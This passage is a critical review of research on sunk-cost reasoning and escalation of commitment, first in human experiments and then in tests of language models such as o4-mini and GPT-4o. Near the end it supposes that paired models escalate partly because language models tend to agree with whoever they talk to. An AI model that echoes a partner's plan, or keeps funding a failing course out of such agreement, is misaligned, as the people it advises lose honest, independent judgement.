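| Avoiding waste | Stopping would make the earlier spending look wasted | Continuing would put to use something already paid for |
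| Nearness to completion | The end is in sight | Little work remains, however much the work so far has cost |
| Biased reading of new information | Commitment makes the prospects look better | The evidence is ambiguous |
| Urge to act | Bad news makes people want to do something | Continuing feels like action and stopping like inaction |

Staw explained escalation as self-justification, which Brockner developed in a 1992 review of escalation theories as a wish to save face. This accounts well for the combined effect of responsibility and bad news in Staw's results. People may also be trying to justify themselves to others. Fox and Staw found in 1979 that people playing an administrator were more committed to their earlier course when the administrator's job was insecure and the policy met resistance. A manager whose career depends on avoiding visible mistakes may have good personal reasons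 to keep a project going, even if the firm would do better to end it.

Loss framing comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. Arkes and Blumer, following the economist Richard Thaler, apply it to two friends with tickets to a football game on the night of a blizzard. One won his ticket and the other paid $12 for his. If the displeasure of losing *x* dollars is √*x*, and sitting in the storm is as bad as losing $12, then the storm is worth −√12, or about −3.5, to the man with the free ticket. If the game itself is worth 3.5 to him, he has no preference between going and staying home.

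His friend is already down $12. If the friend stays at home, he is left with −3.5. If he goes, his total loss of $24 feels like −√24, or −4.9. The game adds 3.5, which leaves him at −1.4, so he would rather go. The storm is as unpleasant for him as for the winner, but it adds to an existing loss, and each further dollar lost hurts less. Someone with no pride at stake and no earlier decision to defend would make the same choice, as long as he adds the old loss to the new one instead of starting again from zero.

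Prospect theory also implies that people especially dislike losses that are certain. Cancelling the plane makes the $9 million loss certain, while finishing it leaves some chance of commercial success. This helps explain why people would finish the plane, but it doesn't easily explain the answers to another of Arkes and Blumer's questions, which involves no risk. People were asked to imagine that they had heated two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and had to throw one away because a friend cancelled. Most had no preference, but 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. Arkes and Blumer think that throwing away the more expensive dinner feels more wasteful.

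A dislike of waste can also stop people from spending. In another story, a bankrupt competitor offers a printing company a much better press for $10,000. When the company had just bought new delivery trucks, 49 of 64 people (77%) took the offer, but only 43 of 81 (53%) did when it had just bought a new press of its own, although the competitor's machine offered the same proportional improvement. Some who refused wrote that they already had a good press that had cost a lot. An agent would make the same mistake if it rejected an easy fix because it had just written a long one.

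Zhu and Feldman (2025) retested the waste account in *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* by repeating three experiments that Arkes published in 1996. Two replicated, and in one of those, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason. People may be wrong about their own reasons, but here their ratings are consistent with their choices.

Sunk costs are hard to separate from nearness to completion, since a project that has used 90% of its budget is usually almost finished. When researchers varied the two independently, their findings cast doubt on how robust the effect of past spending is. Finishing a project because little work remains is often sensible. The plane is unusual because the president already knows that a better one is on sale.

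Some direct evidence supports biased reading. Arkes and Blumer asked new participants to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those told that the plane was 90% finished gave an average of 41.0 out of 100, and those told that it had not been started gave 34.0. Arkes and Blumer don't know whether the higher estimate leads people to continue or follows from a decision they have already made. Schoorman found in 1988 that supervisors gave inflated ratings to employees they had been responsible for hiring. In people, then, commitment may distort the estimate *p* as well as add weight to past spending. But a gap of seven points seems too small to explain why 85% would finish the plane and only 17% would start it.

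Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, tested the urge to act by changing the wording of the options. People escalated more when continuing was described as doing something and stopping as doing nothing than when the descriptions were reversed. The difference averaged 0.37 standard deviations across four experiments. Prompts for agents also contain such wording, so a test of sunk costs in a model should try both descriptions.

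### When somebody else has paid

Sunk costs can affect people's choices even when someone else bore them. Olivola (2018), in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, found this in eight experiments with 6,076 participants. In one scenario, people were more willing to go on eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. It made no difference whether they were close to the person who bore the cost, or whether that person would see their choice. If people persist to justify themselves, they should care much less about money that a stranger has wasted.

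Self-justification can't explain these results, since the participants had made no earlier decision to defend. The lack of an audience effect also counts against the idea that people persist only to look good. Waste avoidance fits more easily, because food that someone else paid for can still go to waste. Loss framing fits if people count other people's losses as well as their own.

Personal responsibility may still strengthen the sunk-cost effect. When Arkes and Blumer changed the plane scenario to be about a company called Acme instead of "you", the share of people who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%. They took this as modest evidence that personal involvement matters. But the share who would start a new plane also fell, from 17% to 5%. The gap between finishing and starting, which is a better measure of the sunk-cost effect, shrank only from 69 points to 58.

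*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reached a similar conclusion in a study of 257 undergraduates. Responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary for it.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, reviewed more than 160 studies of what makes people escalate their commitment to a failing choice. It found strong evidence that earlier spending of money and time is associated with escalation. Pooling studies makes an average more precise, but it doesn't remove a flaw that many of them share, such as stories in which the project that has already cost more is also nearer its end.

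### Attempts to repeat the findings

Staw's result has proved hard to reproduce. Singer and Singer (1986) reran the group in which Staw had found the strongest escalation, people who had made the first choice and then received bad news, but their participants didn't escalate. People who tend to dwell on threats, and people who think outside forces control their lives, cut the funding of their chosen division, while others split the money about equally. Armstrong and colleagues put the average share given to the chosen division at 46% for the 96 participants, compared with 64.8% in Staw's study. Staw's participants gave 46% after good news.

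Armstrong and colleagues then moved the task into marketing, with 365 participants in seven comparisons. They replaced research spending with spending on advertising or product design, and in some versions they shortened the period between decisions from five years to five quarters. All participants had made the first choice themselves. On average, they gave their division 54.1% of the new money after bad news and 55.2% after good news. In five of the seven comparisons, participants gave less after bad news, the opposite of escalation, and the other two differences were not statistically significant. Many participants said they wanted more information, and those who explained their choices typically wanted to spread the risk or avoid an abrupt change until they knew more.

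Neither team included people who had inherited the decision, so they tested Staw's most striking number but not the responsibility effect. In *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) tested both. They gave a Polish translation of Staw's task to 425 people and excluded those who finished implausibly fast or slowly, which left 365, a sample 1.5 times as large as Staw's. Participants put somewhat more money into the division that had done well. Having made the first choice had no detectable effect, either alone (*p* = 0.83) or in combination with bad news (*p* = 0.70).

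Białek and colleagues' replication left out a step in which Staw had asked participants to write a brief explanation of their first choice, because they thought it would also improve people's memory of the facts. Writing a defence of a decision might help commit people to it. If so, the omission matters for language models, which often write out reasons before they act.

Other results are mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure, both since 2021. Białek and colleagues also mention a study by Pedell and colleagues in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, an economics experiment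 modelled on Staw's, found that people's reactions to bad news depended on whether it meant a financial loss and whether they had been responsible for the investment.

The responsibility effect probably exists under some conditions, but nobody has identified them. Staw's 64.8% is therefore a poor benchmark for human behaviour. A model that gave half of the money to its failing division would be giving about as much as people did in most of the later studies.

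Sunk-cost effects without the responsibility element have held up better. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 821 participants to repeat experiments from 2001, in which Soman had found that money already spent influenced people's choices but time already spent did not. On a scale from 0 (no association between past spending and choice) to 1 (a perfect one), money had an effect of 0.23 on which project people chose, compared with 0.32 in the original. Time had an effect of 0.32, compared with Soman's 0.02. When people chose between theatre and concert tickets, time mattered less than money, though the gap was smaller than Soman's. An agent's steps are more like time than money, so Soman's failure to find an effect of time would have been a reason to expect little sunk-cost effect in agents.

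*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) provides the best evidence with real stakes. Online workers counted letters in blocks of Latin words, and those who did well earned a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $10. They then received an unexpected offer to swap it for a ticket with a 20% chance. Of the 268 people who had earned a ticket, 23% refused. The experimenters gave the same 10% ticket to another 197 people without any work, and 7% of those refused the swap. Some people evidently keep whatever they own, but that accounts for only about a third of the refusals among those who had worked. The task is a much cleaner test than the plane story, because one ticket is better by any measure and neither choice requires further work. More than three quarters of the people who had worked for the worse ticket gave it up at once.

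### From one choice to a long project

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who read a short hypothetical scenario and made one choice. Their choices may not predict what they do when something is at stake. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) tested the same participants both ways and found the usual sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios but the reverse effect in actual behaviour. Ronayne and colleagues are more optimistic about hypothetical questions because they built a set of eight whose results matched those of their lottery task well. The disagreement matters for language models because asking a model what it would do with a failing project is much easier than giving it one.

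A single choice also can't show whether people persist when bad news keeps coming. Staw's participants received five years of results on one sheet and then made their last decision. In later experiments with repeated bad news, which Armstrong and colleagues cite, people escalated at first and then stopped. Garland, Sandefur and Rogers reported in 1990 that commitment fell in oil exploration, where each dry well adds to the sunk cost but is also bad news about the field. A person who puts more money into a failing project once may therefore still abandon it a month later, and an experiment with one decision would miss the abandonment.

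Entrapment experiments are closer to an agent's run. People in them keep giving up small amounts of time or money while they wait to reach a goal, like somebody at a bus stop who wonders whether to take a taxi. It is hard to tell whether those who keep waiting are making a mistake. Northcraft and Wolf pointed out in 1984 that waiting longer can make the bus more likely to arrive, in which case staying may be right.

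People working on real projects also have a chance, which a fifteen-minute exercise doesn't give them, to learn the work well enough to judge bad news. This familiarity may weaken escalation. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found no escalation in 1989 when employees of a single organisation made a familiar kind of decision about selling expenses. However, real projects also involve colleagues who remember who proposed the plan, and concern for careers and reputations may strengthen escalation.

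## Human tests of new decision-makers and stopping rules

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, were the first to compare several ways of reducing people's commitment to a losing course of action. Their participants made an investment, received bad news about it, and then decided how much more to invest. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, describe the six techniques as follows.

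| Technique | What it involved | Did people invest less in the failing course? |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough deliberation | Listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option before deciding | No |
| Minimum targets | Naming levels of performance that, if missed, would lead to a change of policy | Yes |
| Less threatening failure | Easing people's need to justify the decision to themselves and others | Yes |
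| Decisions as a sign of ability | Telling people that their decisions reliably showed how able they were | No |
| Accountability for the process | Telling people that others would judge how they went about deciding | Yes |
| Accountability for the outcome | Telling people that others would judge how well their first investment turned out | No, they invested more |

The findings in the last two rows have the most obvious practical use. If they are right, a firm that judges managers by results encourages them to continue failing projects, and it could remove that encouragement by judging how they make decisions instead. Thorough deliberation may have failed because somebody who wants to continue can easily write a list that favors continuing.

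The accountability results have not replicated. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) kept as close as they could to the original materials and procedure and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They also found no effect when they tried again with more participants and a stronger manipulation. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists this as the only replication of Simonson and Staw, so the evidence for minimum targets and less threatening failure still comes largely from the original experiment.

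*Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* suggests one reason why the effect might appear in some studies and not others. Process accountability is supposed to work by making people search for information in a less biased way. This takes time, so it should help more at later stages of a project, and a short experiment might miss the effect. But Simonson and Staw's result also came from an experiment, so this can't easily explain why they found an effect and the replication did not.

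### Executives and a failing product

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) asked senior executives to decide whether to launch a new product. The executives later received poor results and had to choose whether to continue or stop. Unlike Staw's task with two divisions, this one had a defensible right answer. Boulding and colleagues gave 20 academic experts the financial information for the later decision, and all 20 chose to stop.

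In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) report that 14 of 41 managers (34%) continued with a failing plan in the control condition, and between 45% and 100% did in the other conditions. Some of the persistence therefore seems to come from how managers read the figures, and even a perfect remedy for escalation would not remove that part.

Boulding and colleagues tested five decision aids. Two improved the information executives had, one by drawing attention to the uncertainty and possible bad outcomes, and the other by drawing attention to what the money could earn elsewhere. Neither reduced persistence much. Two others were stopping rules that executives committed to at launch. A rule they wrote themselves also had little effect, but one set for them worked considerably better. The fifth aid, bringing in a new decision-maker for the later choice, worked slightly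 better still. None of the five reduced persistence to the level of the control condition.

According to Pala and colleagues, better information didn't help because managers distorted it to justify their commitment, and the two best aids worked because they depended less on how managers interpreted it. Managers who thought they could control the uncertainties also persisted.

Pala and colleagues' own experiment gives slightly more reason to think that information helps. Business students played a director of a supermarket chain who had long supported a discounting strategy. They wrote a paragraph in favour of the strategy and invested up to €1 million in it. After bad news, students without any aid invested an average of €624,000, compared with €489,000 for those who also received a list of factors that affect the business and €433,000 for those who received a diagram of how the factors influence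 one another. The diagram group differed significantly from the unaided group, but the difference between the diagram and list groups could easily be chance. Even the unaided students cut their investment by about €150,000, so they also reacted to the bad news, but less strongly.

### Why self-set targets worked in one study and not the other

Simonson and Staw found that people became less committed when they set their own minimum targets, while Boulding and colleagues found that self-specified rules made little difference. However, Simonson and Staw measured how much money people invested, and Boulding and colleagues measured whether people stopped. If a target led someone to give a failing project 50% of a budget instead of 60%, that would count as a success in the first experiment, but the same person might have continued in the second.

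The executives may also have set their targets too low. They wrote their rules at launch, when they had just decided that the product was a good idea, so they might have chosen minimums that even a poor result would meet. Alternatively, they may have set sensible targets and then ignored them. Having someone else write the rules would address the first problem, but the second would require someone to enforce them. To find out which happened, an experimenter would have to record every rule and check whether the later result violated it.

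If the first possibility is correct, independence may matter more than timing, because people can become attached to a project as soon as they approve it. In Boulding and colleagues' experiment, both kinds of rule dated from the launch, before the executives had any failure to defend, but only the predetermined rule helped much.

### Replacing the manager

Staw and Ross recommended in 1987 that firms replace the original decision-makers partway through a project, or have different people make the first and later decisions. They also recommended telling competent managers that a decision that turned out badly had been good when they made it, so that they would feel less need to rescue it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, tested both recommendations on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm.

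The firm's managers helped write the scenario. In it, a division had set aside $100,000 six months earlier for demonstrations and support staff, hoping to make a $1 million sale. It had since spent $60,000, and the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Participants could stop, or they could risk the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of getting the $100,000 back. Continuing was a bad bet because it cost $40,000 for an expected return of $20,000.

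Half the participants read that they had approved the spending themselves, and half that their predecessor had. They also read feedback that either praised whoever had approved it for good judgement, or blamed them for poor judgement and called the lost sale a possible disaster. The table shows how many chose to continue.

| Who approved the spending | Feedback praised the decision | Feedback blamed the decision |
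|---|---|---|
| The participant | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Across all feedback conditions, replacement made little difference, with 50% of the original decision-makers continuing compared with 45% of the newcomers. But newcomers were much less likely to continue after praise than the people who had approved the spending, and more likely to continue after blame. Barton and colleagues therefore call their support for replacement conditional.

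Participants also gave the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the remaining money. The correct answer is 40%, because at that point spending $40,000 has an expected return of $40,000. Newcomers gave averages of 40.9% after praise and 39.6% after blame. The original decision-makers averaged 29.1% after praise, which is too low, and 48.6% after blame, which is too high. On this measure, blame would lead people to give up on projects that were worth finishing. The newcomers' averages make them look somewhat more accurate than they were, since individual answers varied widely and 45% of newcomers had just accepted the gamble at 20%.

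Barton and colleagues conclude that a firm should keep the original manager and present disappointing results in a negative light. That conclusion goes further than their data, because participants only imagined having approved the spending and nobody's career was at stake. In a real firm, managers who expect blame also have a reason to hide bad news, which is why Staw and Ross wanted firms to reward honest reporting as much as success.

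The effect of praise also seems to contradict Simonson and Staw's finding that people persisted less when failure was less threatening, but the two manipulations differed somewhat. Barton and colleagues' positive feedback told people that their judgement had been good, which they could take as a reason to trust the project. A manager who says "nobody will hold this against you" eases the fear of failure without endorsing the plan. Praised participants who had approved the spending did see less risk in continuing than blamed ones, but the feedback made no significant difference to the risk newcomers perceived.

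Replacement may also be the wrong remedy when the investment is a real option, which gives a firm the right, but not the obligation, to invest further later. For example, a firm that builds a small pilot plant can expand or close it after seeing the results. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) found that in such settings it was better to keep the same decision-maker, even where escalation was otherwise likely. A plausible reason is that someone who treated the first investment as a way to learn expects to choose later whether to continue, so closing the plant doesn't mean the original decision was wrong.

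### Banks that change their managers

Bank loans let researchers study the effect of replacing a decision-maker outside the laboratory. When a borrower gets into trouble, the bank has to set money aside for the expected loss and may eventually write the loan off. The manager who approved the loan has a reason to delay both steps. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that turnover among senior managers predicted larger provisions for bad loans and larger write-offs.

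One would expect this if newcomers are readier to admit that a loan has failed. But a bank with many bad loans is also more likely to dismiss its managers, and the losses might have come to light anyway. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri avoided this problem by studying government-owned banks in India, whose chief executives have to leave at a fixed retirement age. The timing of these departures doesn't depend on the state of the loan book, so dismissal for poor results can't explain why more bad loans come to light after them.

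Even when the predecessor has retired, a new chief executive can gain by writing off too much at once, because the predecessor takes the blame and later profits look better by comparison. Larger write-offs after a handover could therefore reflect honesty about old loans, exaggeration or both. A bank can also recognise a loss in its accounts and still lend the borrower more money, so a write-off doesn't show that the bank has ended the investment.

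McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied a bank that monitored risky borrowers more closely and moved them to different decision-makers. Both measures reduced errors of commitment, but bank staff avoided putting borrowers into the risk categories that would trigger these measures. A rule that depends on someone's report of trouble gives that person a reason not to report it.

Changing the decision-maker can also make budget forecasts less honest, according to an experiment described by the American Accounting Association. A subordinate proposes a project, and a superior decides whether to fund it and later whether to continue. If the same superior makes both decisions, the subordinate has a reason to forecast honestly at the start, because a reputation for reliable figures will help when the project needs more money. A change of superior weakens that incentive. The new superior may well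 be more sceptical about overruns, but the subordinate may also have understated the costs by more in the first forecast.

### Troubled software projects

The information-systems researcher Mark Keil and his colleagues have studied de-escalation in large software projects. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* draws on this work. At Denver's new airport, de-escalation meant redirecting the project. After the automated baggage system repeatedly delayed the opening, the city eventually built a conventional system alongside it. In 1993, the London Stock Exchange abandoned Taurus, a planned system for settling share trades without paper.

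Pala and colleagues list several conditions that led to de-escalation in earlier research, including a change of project leader, a change in top management's support, pressure from outside the organisation, and tolerance for failure within it. The cases are good evidence that huge projects can change course, but it is hard to tell from them which condition was responsible. Sponsors have often already lost patience by the time a failing project gets a new leader, so the project might have ended under the old leader too.

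The airport also shows why stopping rules are harder to write for projects than for product launches. A firm can agree to drop a valve if it has less than a quarter of the market after two years. For the baggage system, a rule like "stop if it doesn't work by October" would have left open what to do instead, since the airport needed a way to move luggage.

### When a stopping rule becomes a target

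A stopping rule also works only if the person applying it follows it. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave master's students in business a case about the Quality Valve Company, which made emission valves for vehicles. Some participants launched a new valve and then reviewed it after two years. Others only reviewed the valve, after taking over from someone else who had launched and managed it. Some in each group also read that the valve had to reach a minimum market share.

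The valve's market share always fell just short of the minimum. In one experiment, the minimum was 25% and the valve had 23.75%. In the other, participants had instructions to end the project if the share was below 10%, and the valve had 9.5%. The table shows the percentage of participants who decided to continue.

| Market share and reviewer | With a minimum | Without a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 23.75%, launched the valve | 77% | 67% |
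| 23.75%, newcomer | 69% | 36% |
| 9.5%, launched the valve | 65% | 60% |
| 9.5%, newcomer | 56% | 25% |

Applied literally, the rule would have ended the project every time, but more than half of the people in every group that had a rule broke it. Newcomers with a rule were about twice as likely to continue the project as newcomers without one. The rule also cancelled most of the benefit of replacing the original decision-makers. Newcomers without a rule continued much less often than the people who had launched the valve, but with a rule the difference was no longer significant.

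Liang proposes that people treat the minimum as a goal and try harder to reach a goal when it is close. Participants who had a minimum did rate the valve's results as less bad and the company's objective as more attainable. Another explanation reflects less well on the experiment. A newcomer can infer from a 25% minimum what the company considers acceptable, and may reasonably think that 23.75% isn't so bad. Participants without a minimum could compare the result only with the original, higher forecast.

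Either way, the experiment tested a stated minimum that people were free to ignore, a weaker remedy than a rule that takes effect automatically. It also tested only results just short of that minimum. If the valve had held 12% of the market against a minimum of 25%, the result might well have been the opposite, because the rule would have made the failure more obvious. Liang still advises companies to use stopping rules and to train newcomers to commit to them.

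The near misses make it important to decide in advance who can grant exceptions. If the project's reviewer can grant them, a result of 23.75% can lead to an argument over whether another year would bring the missing 1.25 points. Somebody with no stake in the valve could judge that argument instead. Allowing no exceptions would avoid the argument, but it would sometimes end a good project.

### What a newcomer inherits

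A new manager isn't responsible for the original decision but may still share the previous manager's optimism about it. Biyalogorsky and colleagues used an earlier version of the valve case to separate the effects of responsibility and optimism. A company had to decide whether to spend $2.5 million on machinery for making an improved valve. In the high-involvement group, participants made the decision themselves, heard that success could put them on the fast track to senior management, and became the valve's brand manager if they launched it. In the low-involvement group, participants gave their estimates anonymously to a boss, who made the decision, and then spent the next two years on another project.

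All participants then learned that the valve's market share was well below the forecast because of a production problem the company could not correct. In a revised report, an analyst estimated that the expected value of continuing was lower than the guaranteed cash from dropping the valve and selling the machinery. Of the 130 participants whose answers counted, 68 (52%) chose to continue.

High involvement made continuing more likely, which is consistent with self-justification. But when Biyalogorsky and colleagues controlled for participants' beliefs about the valve's prospects at the second decision, the direct effect of involvement was no longer significant (*p* = 0.12). They conclude that escalation occurred mainly because people gave too much weight to their early positive beliefs, even when they had not made the launch decision.

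Early beliefs deserve some weight, since a promising product can have two bad years. But in this experiment, the analyst's new figures had already combined the original forecast with the market results. Anyone who adjusted those figures upwards because the valve had once looked good was counting the original forecast twice. A newcomer who has studied the original proposal can make this mistake as easily as its author.

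In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that responsibility for the original choice had no effect on reinvestment beyond the stronger preference that came with it. Newcomers who also preferred the chosen option reinvested about as much as the people who had chosen it. So replacing a manager with a colleague who always thought the project was a good idea may do very little to reduce reinvestment.

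A new decision-maker's relationship to the previous one can also affect how much they invest in a failing plan. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, used Staw's task with 55 students who took over from a previous participant. This predecessor had invested $5 million in the consumer division, which then did worse than the other division. Half the students first imagined what the predecessor had thought and felt when making the decision, and the rest tried to judge it objectively. Those who took the predecessor's perspective put more of the next $10 million into the consumer division, a difference of 0.58 standard deviations.

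The effect also appeared outside the investment story. In a second experiment, 54 students took over from a manager who had hired an employee called Ken. Ken's first big project had run late and over budget, and he had lost an important contract. Students who had earlier imagined a day from the manager's point of view gave Ken a larger pay rise and more holiday than students who had described the manager's day.

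A third experiment used 33 economics students, who should have known to ignore sunk costs. Those who had just written about working with other people invested more in the failing division than those who had written about working alone. They also felt worse about themselves after seeing the bad results, although somebody else had made the original decision. Gunia and colleagues take this as evidence that people can feel a need to justify someone else's decision. They recommend choosing outsiders with as little connection as possible to the original decision-maker.

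These experiments were small, and two of the three results only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04). None of them included people who had made the first decision themselves, so they can't show whether a sympathetic newcomer is any worse than the original manager. They show that newcomers differ, which may be one reason why tests of replacement disagree. The mixed result that FORRT lists for Staw's experiment came from a direct test of replacement, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*

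At handover, the newcomer to the valve project therefore needs the current market share, the cause of the production problem, the remaining costs and the price that the machinery would fetch. They don't need the proposal that persuaded the company to launch, at least until they have formed their own view. However, the proposal may contain facts that nobody recorded elsewhere, and the outgoing manager usually knows the project best. Asking the manager for findings without a recommendation could preserve most of that knowledge. None of these experiments compared a newcomer who received only the findings with one who also heard the case for continuing.

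## Investment scenarios put to language models

A researcher can give Staw's task to a language model simply by pasting the case into a prompt and asking for an allocation, and can repeat this thousands of times. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), Barkett, Long and Kröger ran 6,500 trials in four studies with o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They concluded that the model decided sensibly alone but escalated when it worked with a peer or played a character under pressure. Their evidence is much better for the sensible decisions than for the escalation.

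### One model and two divisions

The first study used the same four groups, two divisions and sums of money as Staw, with 500 trials in each group. The table shows how much of the final $20 million went, on average, to the division that had received the original $10 million.

| Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
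| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

Staw's students gave 64.8% of the money to a failing division they had chosen, whereas the model gave 23%, and never more than $8 million in any of 500 trials. The model also gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen than to one it had inherited, which is the reverse of the responsibility effect.

That reversal is only $0.53 million, less than 3% of the budget. It amounts to 0.54 standard deviations because the model's answers varied little. The two conditions also differed in what the model was told about management. When the model had made the original choice, Barkett and colleagues told it that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement. When a predecessor had made it, they told the model that management had been unhappy with the earlier leadership. Either message could change how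 readily the model cuts funding, so the difference may have nothing to do with responsibility.

The model gave between 71% and 77% of the money to whichever division was doing better. Barkett and colleagues call its behaviour "rational divestment", which is too generous because the task has no correct answer. If anything, past investment counted slightly against a division. When the model had made the first choice, it gave the better division $14.41 million if that division had received the original $10 million, and $15.35 million if it had not. An investor trying to protect earlier spending would have done the opposite. The model's choice is also easy to defend, because a division that recovers without extra money looks stronger than one that needed it.

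The wording of the task may have helped the model disregard sunk costs. Barkett and colleagues asked it to base its allocation on what each division could contribute to future earnings. This is close to an instruction to consider only future returns, and developers train language models to follow instructions.

### Advising a vice-president

In the second study, o4-mini played a financial consultant. A vice-president had made the first investment alone and, after seeing the results, proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to move the money to the other one. Barkett and colleagues report that the model supported escalation in 26% of 2,000 trials. But their count includes every trial in which the model backed the vice-president, even when the plan was to move the money. Of the 520 endorsements, 492 were for moving it and 28 for reinvesting.

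| Results so far | Backed a plan to reinvest | Backed a plan to move the money |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.6% | 85.8% |
| Bad | 0.0% | 12.6% |

The model never backed reinvestment in a failing division, but it also declined to back 87% of the plans to take money out of one. After good results, it usually supported taking money away from the recovering division, although in the first study it had given such a division more than 70% of the funds. These answers are hard to reconcile with any single view of the company. The scoring may have recorded something other than agreement with the vice-president, in which case the lack of support for reinvestment isn't reliable evidence against escalation.

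### Pairs of models

The third study had two models exchange three rounds of messages before a decision. In all 500 trials, a division that the models were responsible for funding had bad results. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 99.2% of the 251 trials where the models were peers who decided together, and in 46.2% of the 249 trials where one model was a vice-president who decided and the other was an assistant who could only advise.

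If this is right, discussion can turn a model that readily cuts its losses into one that almost never does, which would matter for any system where several agents confer. But the published numbers leave a lot of doubt. Barkett and colleagues don't state how much money counted as escalation. They list the average share given to the consumer division as 0.462 with a vice-president and 0.992 with peers, but these figures repeat the escalation rates. If they were real shares, the average over all trials would be about 0.728, but the paper gives 0.487.

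The 0.487 may well be correct, but we can learn little about escalation from it, because it is the share for the consumer division and the failing division may have been the industrial one in some trials. If each division had been failing in half the trials, the average would be close to 0.5 even if every pair had put all its money into the failing division.

Barkett and colleagues also misdescribe the statistical test. They say that 68 escalating pairs would be expected in each condition if the arrangement made no difference. But there were 364 escalating pairs in total, so the expected number is about 182, and 68 is the expected number of pairs that did *not* escalate. This may only be a slip in the text, but the main result depends on the escalating and non-escalating pairs being labelled correctly.

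Even if peers did escalate, they may not have been protecting past spending. Language models often agree with whoever they are talking to, so two peers could settle on whichever plan one of them mentioned first. Three rounds of discussion also fill the context with arguments for that plan. An experimenter could check this by giving pairs a decision someone else had made, or by showing them good results. Barkett and colleagues tested neither condition, so we can't tell from the study whether responsibility or bad news contributed to the pairs' choices.

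### A character with a stake in the division

For the last study, Barkett and colleagues wrote a character for o4-mini to play: a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than two decades. That division was declining while a rival gained momentum. The character's stock options depended on the failing division, and their reputation and job were at risk. They were also going through a divorce and paying for a child's college. When asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the failing division 68.95% on average.

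This character has a selfish reason to fund the division, because more money might raise the value of the options. That reason would be equally strong if the company had never invested in the division. The model may also have simply played its role well. The prompt describes someone who struggles to let go, and asks the model to decide as a leader who faces sunk costs and worries about their reputation. A novelist given the same prompt would probably have the character make the same choice, even if the novelist were not prone to sunk-cost reasoning.

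Barkett and colleagues had no control condition that could separate these explanations. Tying the options to the rival division would test for self-interest, and reducing two decades of support to two weeks would test for attachment to the past. They instead compared the average with an even split. But o4-mini gave failing divisions only about a quarter of the money in the first study, so the shift caused by the character may be larger than they calculated.

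The 2,000 trials also provide less information than you would expect from so many. The median and lower quartile of the allocations were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and maximum were both 83.60%, so at least a quarter of the answers were exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter were exactly 83.60%. If nearly all the answers were one of these two numbers, the average would be almost exactly the one reported. Running the same prompt another thousand times would measure o4-mini's reaction to this one story more precisely, but it would tell us nothing about other stories or other models.

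### The same decision, credited to someone else

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested far more models, 20 in total. They wrote templates for 30 biases and had GPT-4o fill them in with details from 200 management situations, which produced 1,000 tests of each bias.

In the escalation test, a model reads about a past decision and evidence that it should have gone differently. It then rates its intention to change the decision on a scale from 0% to 100%. In one version the decision was the model's own, and in the other it was someone else's. The score is

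(*r*ₒₜₕₑᵣ − *r*ₒwₙ) / max(*r*ₒₜₕₑᵣ, *r*ₒwₙ)

where *r* is the rating, so a positive score means that the model is more reluctant to change its own decision. A model that gave 80% for someone else's decision and 70% for its own would score 0.125.

GPT-4o averaged 0.12 on this test, compared with 0.60 for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Across all the models, escalation ranked 21st of the 30 biases. Average scores were strongly negative on two other tests that bear on persistence, one for status-quo bias and one for the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell winners too early and keep losers too long. Malberg and colleagues interpret these negative scores as a preference for change.

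The escalation test measures something like the responsibility effect and doesn't mention sunk costs. GPT-4o was slightly reluctant to change its own decisions, which is the opposite of what o4-mini did in Staw's task, but both differences are small. A model may also take "you made this decision" as a hint that there were good reasons for it.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) misreports this result. It says Malberg and colleagues found that models recommend continuing failing projects when sunk costs are mentioned, even where expected value favours stopping. The escalation test includes no sunk cost and no calculation of expected value, so it doesn't support this claim, which would have been the most direct evidence of sunk-cost reasoning in this literature.

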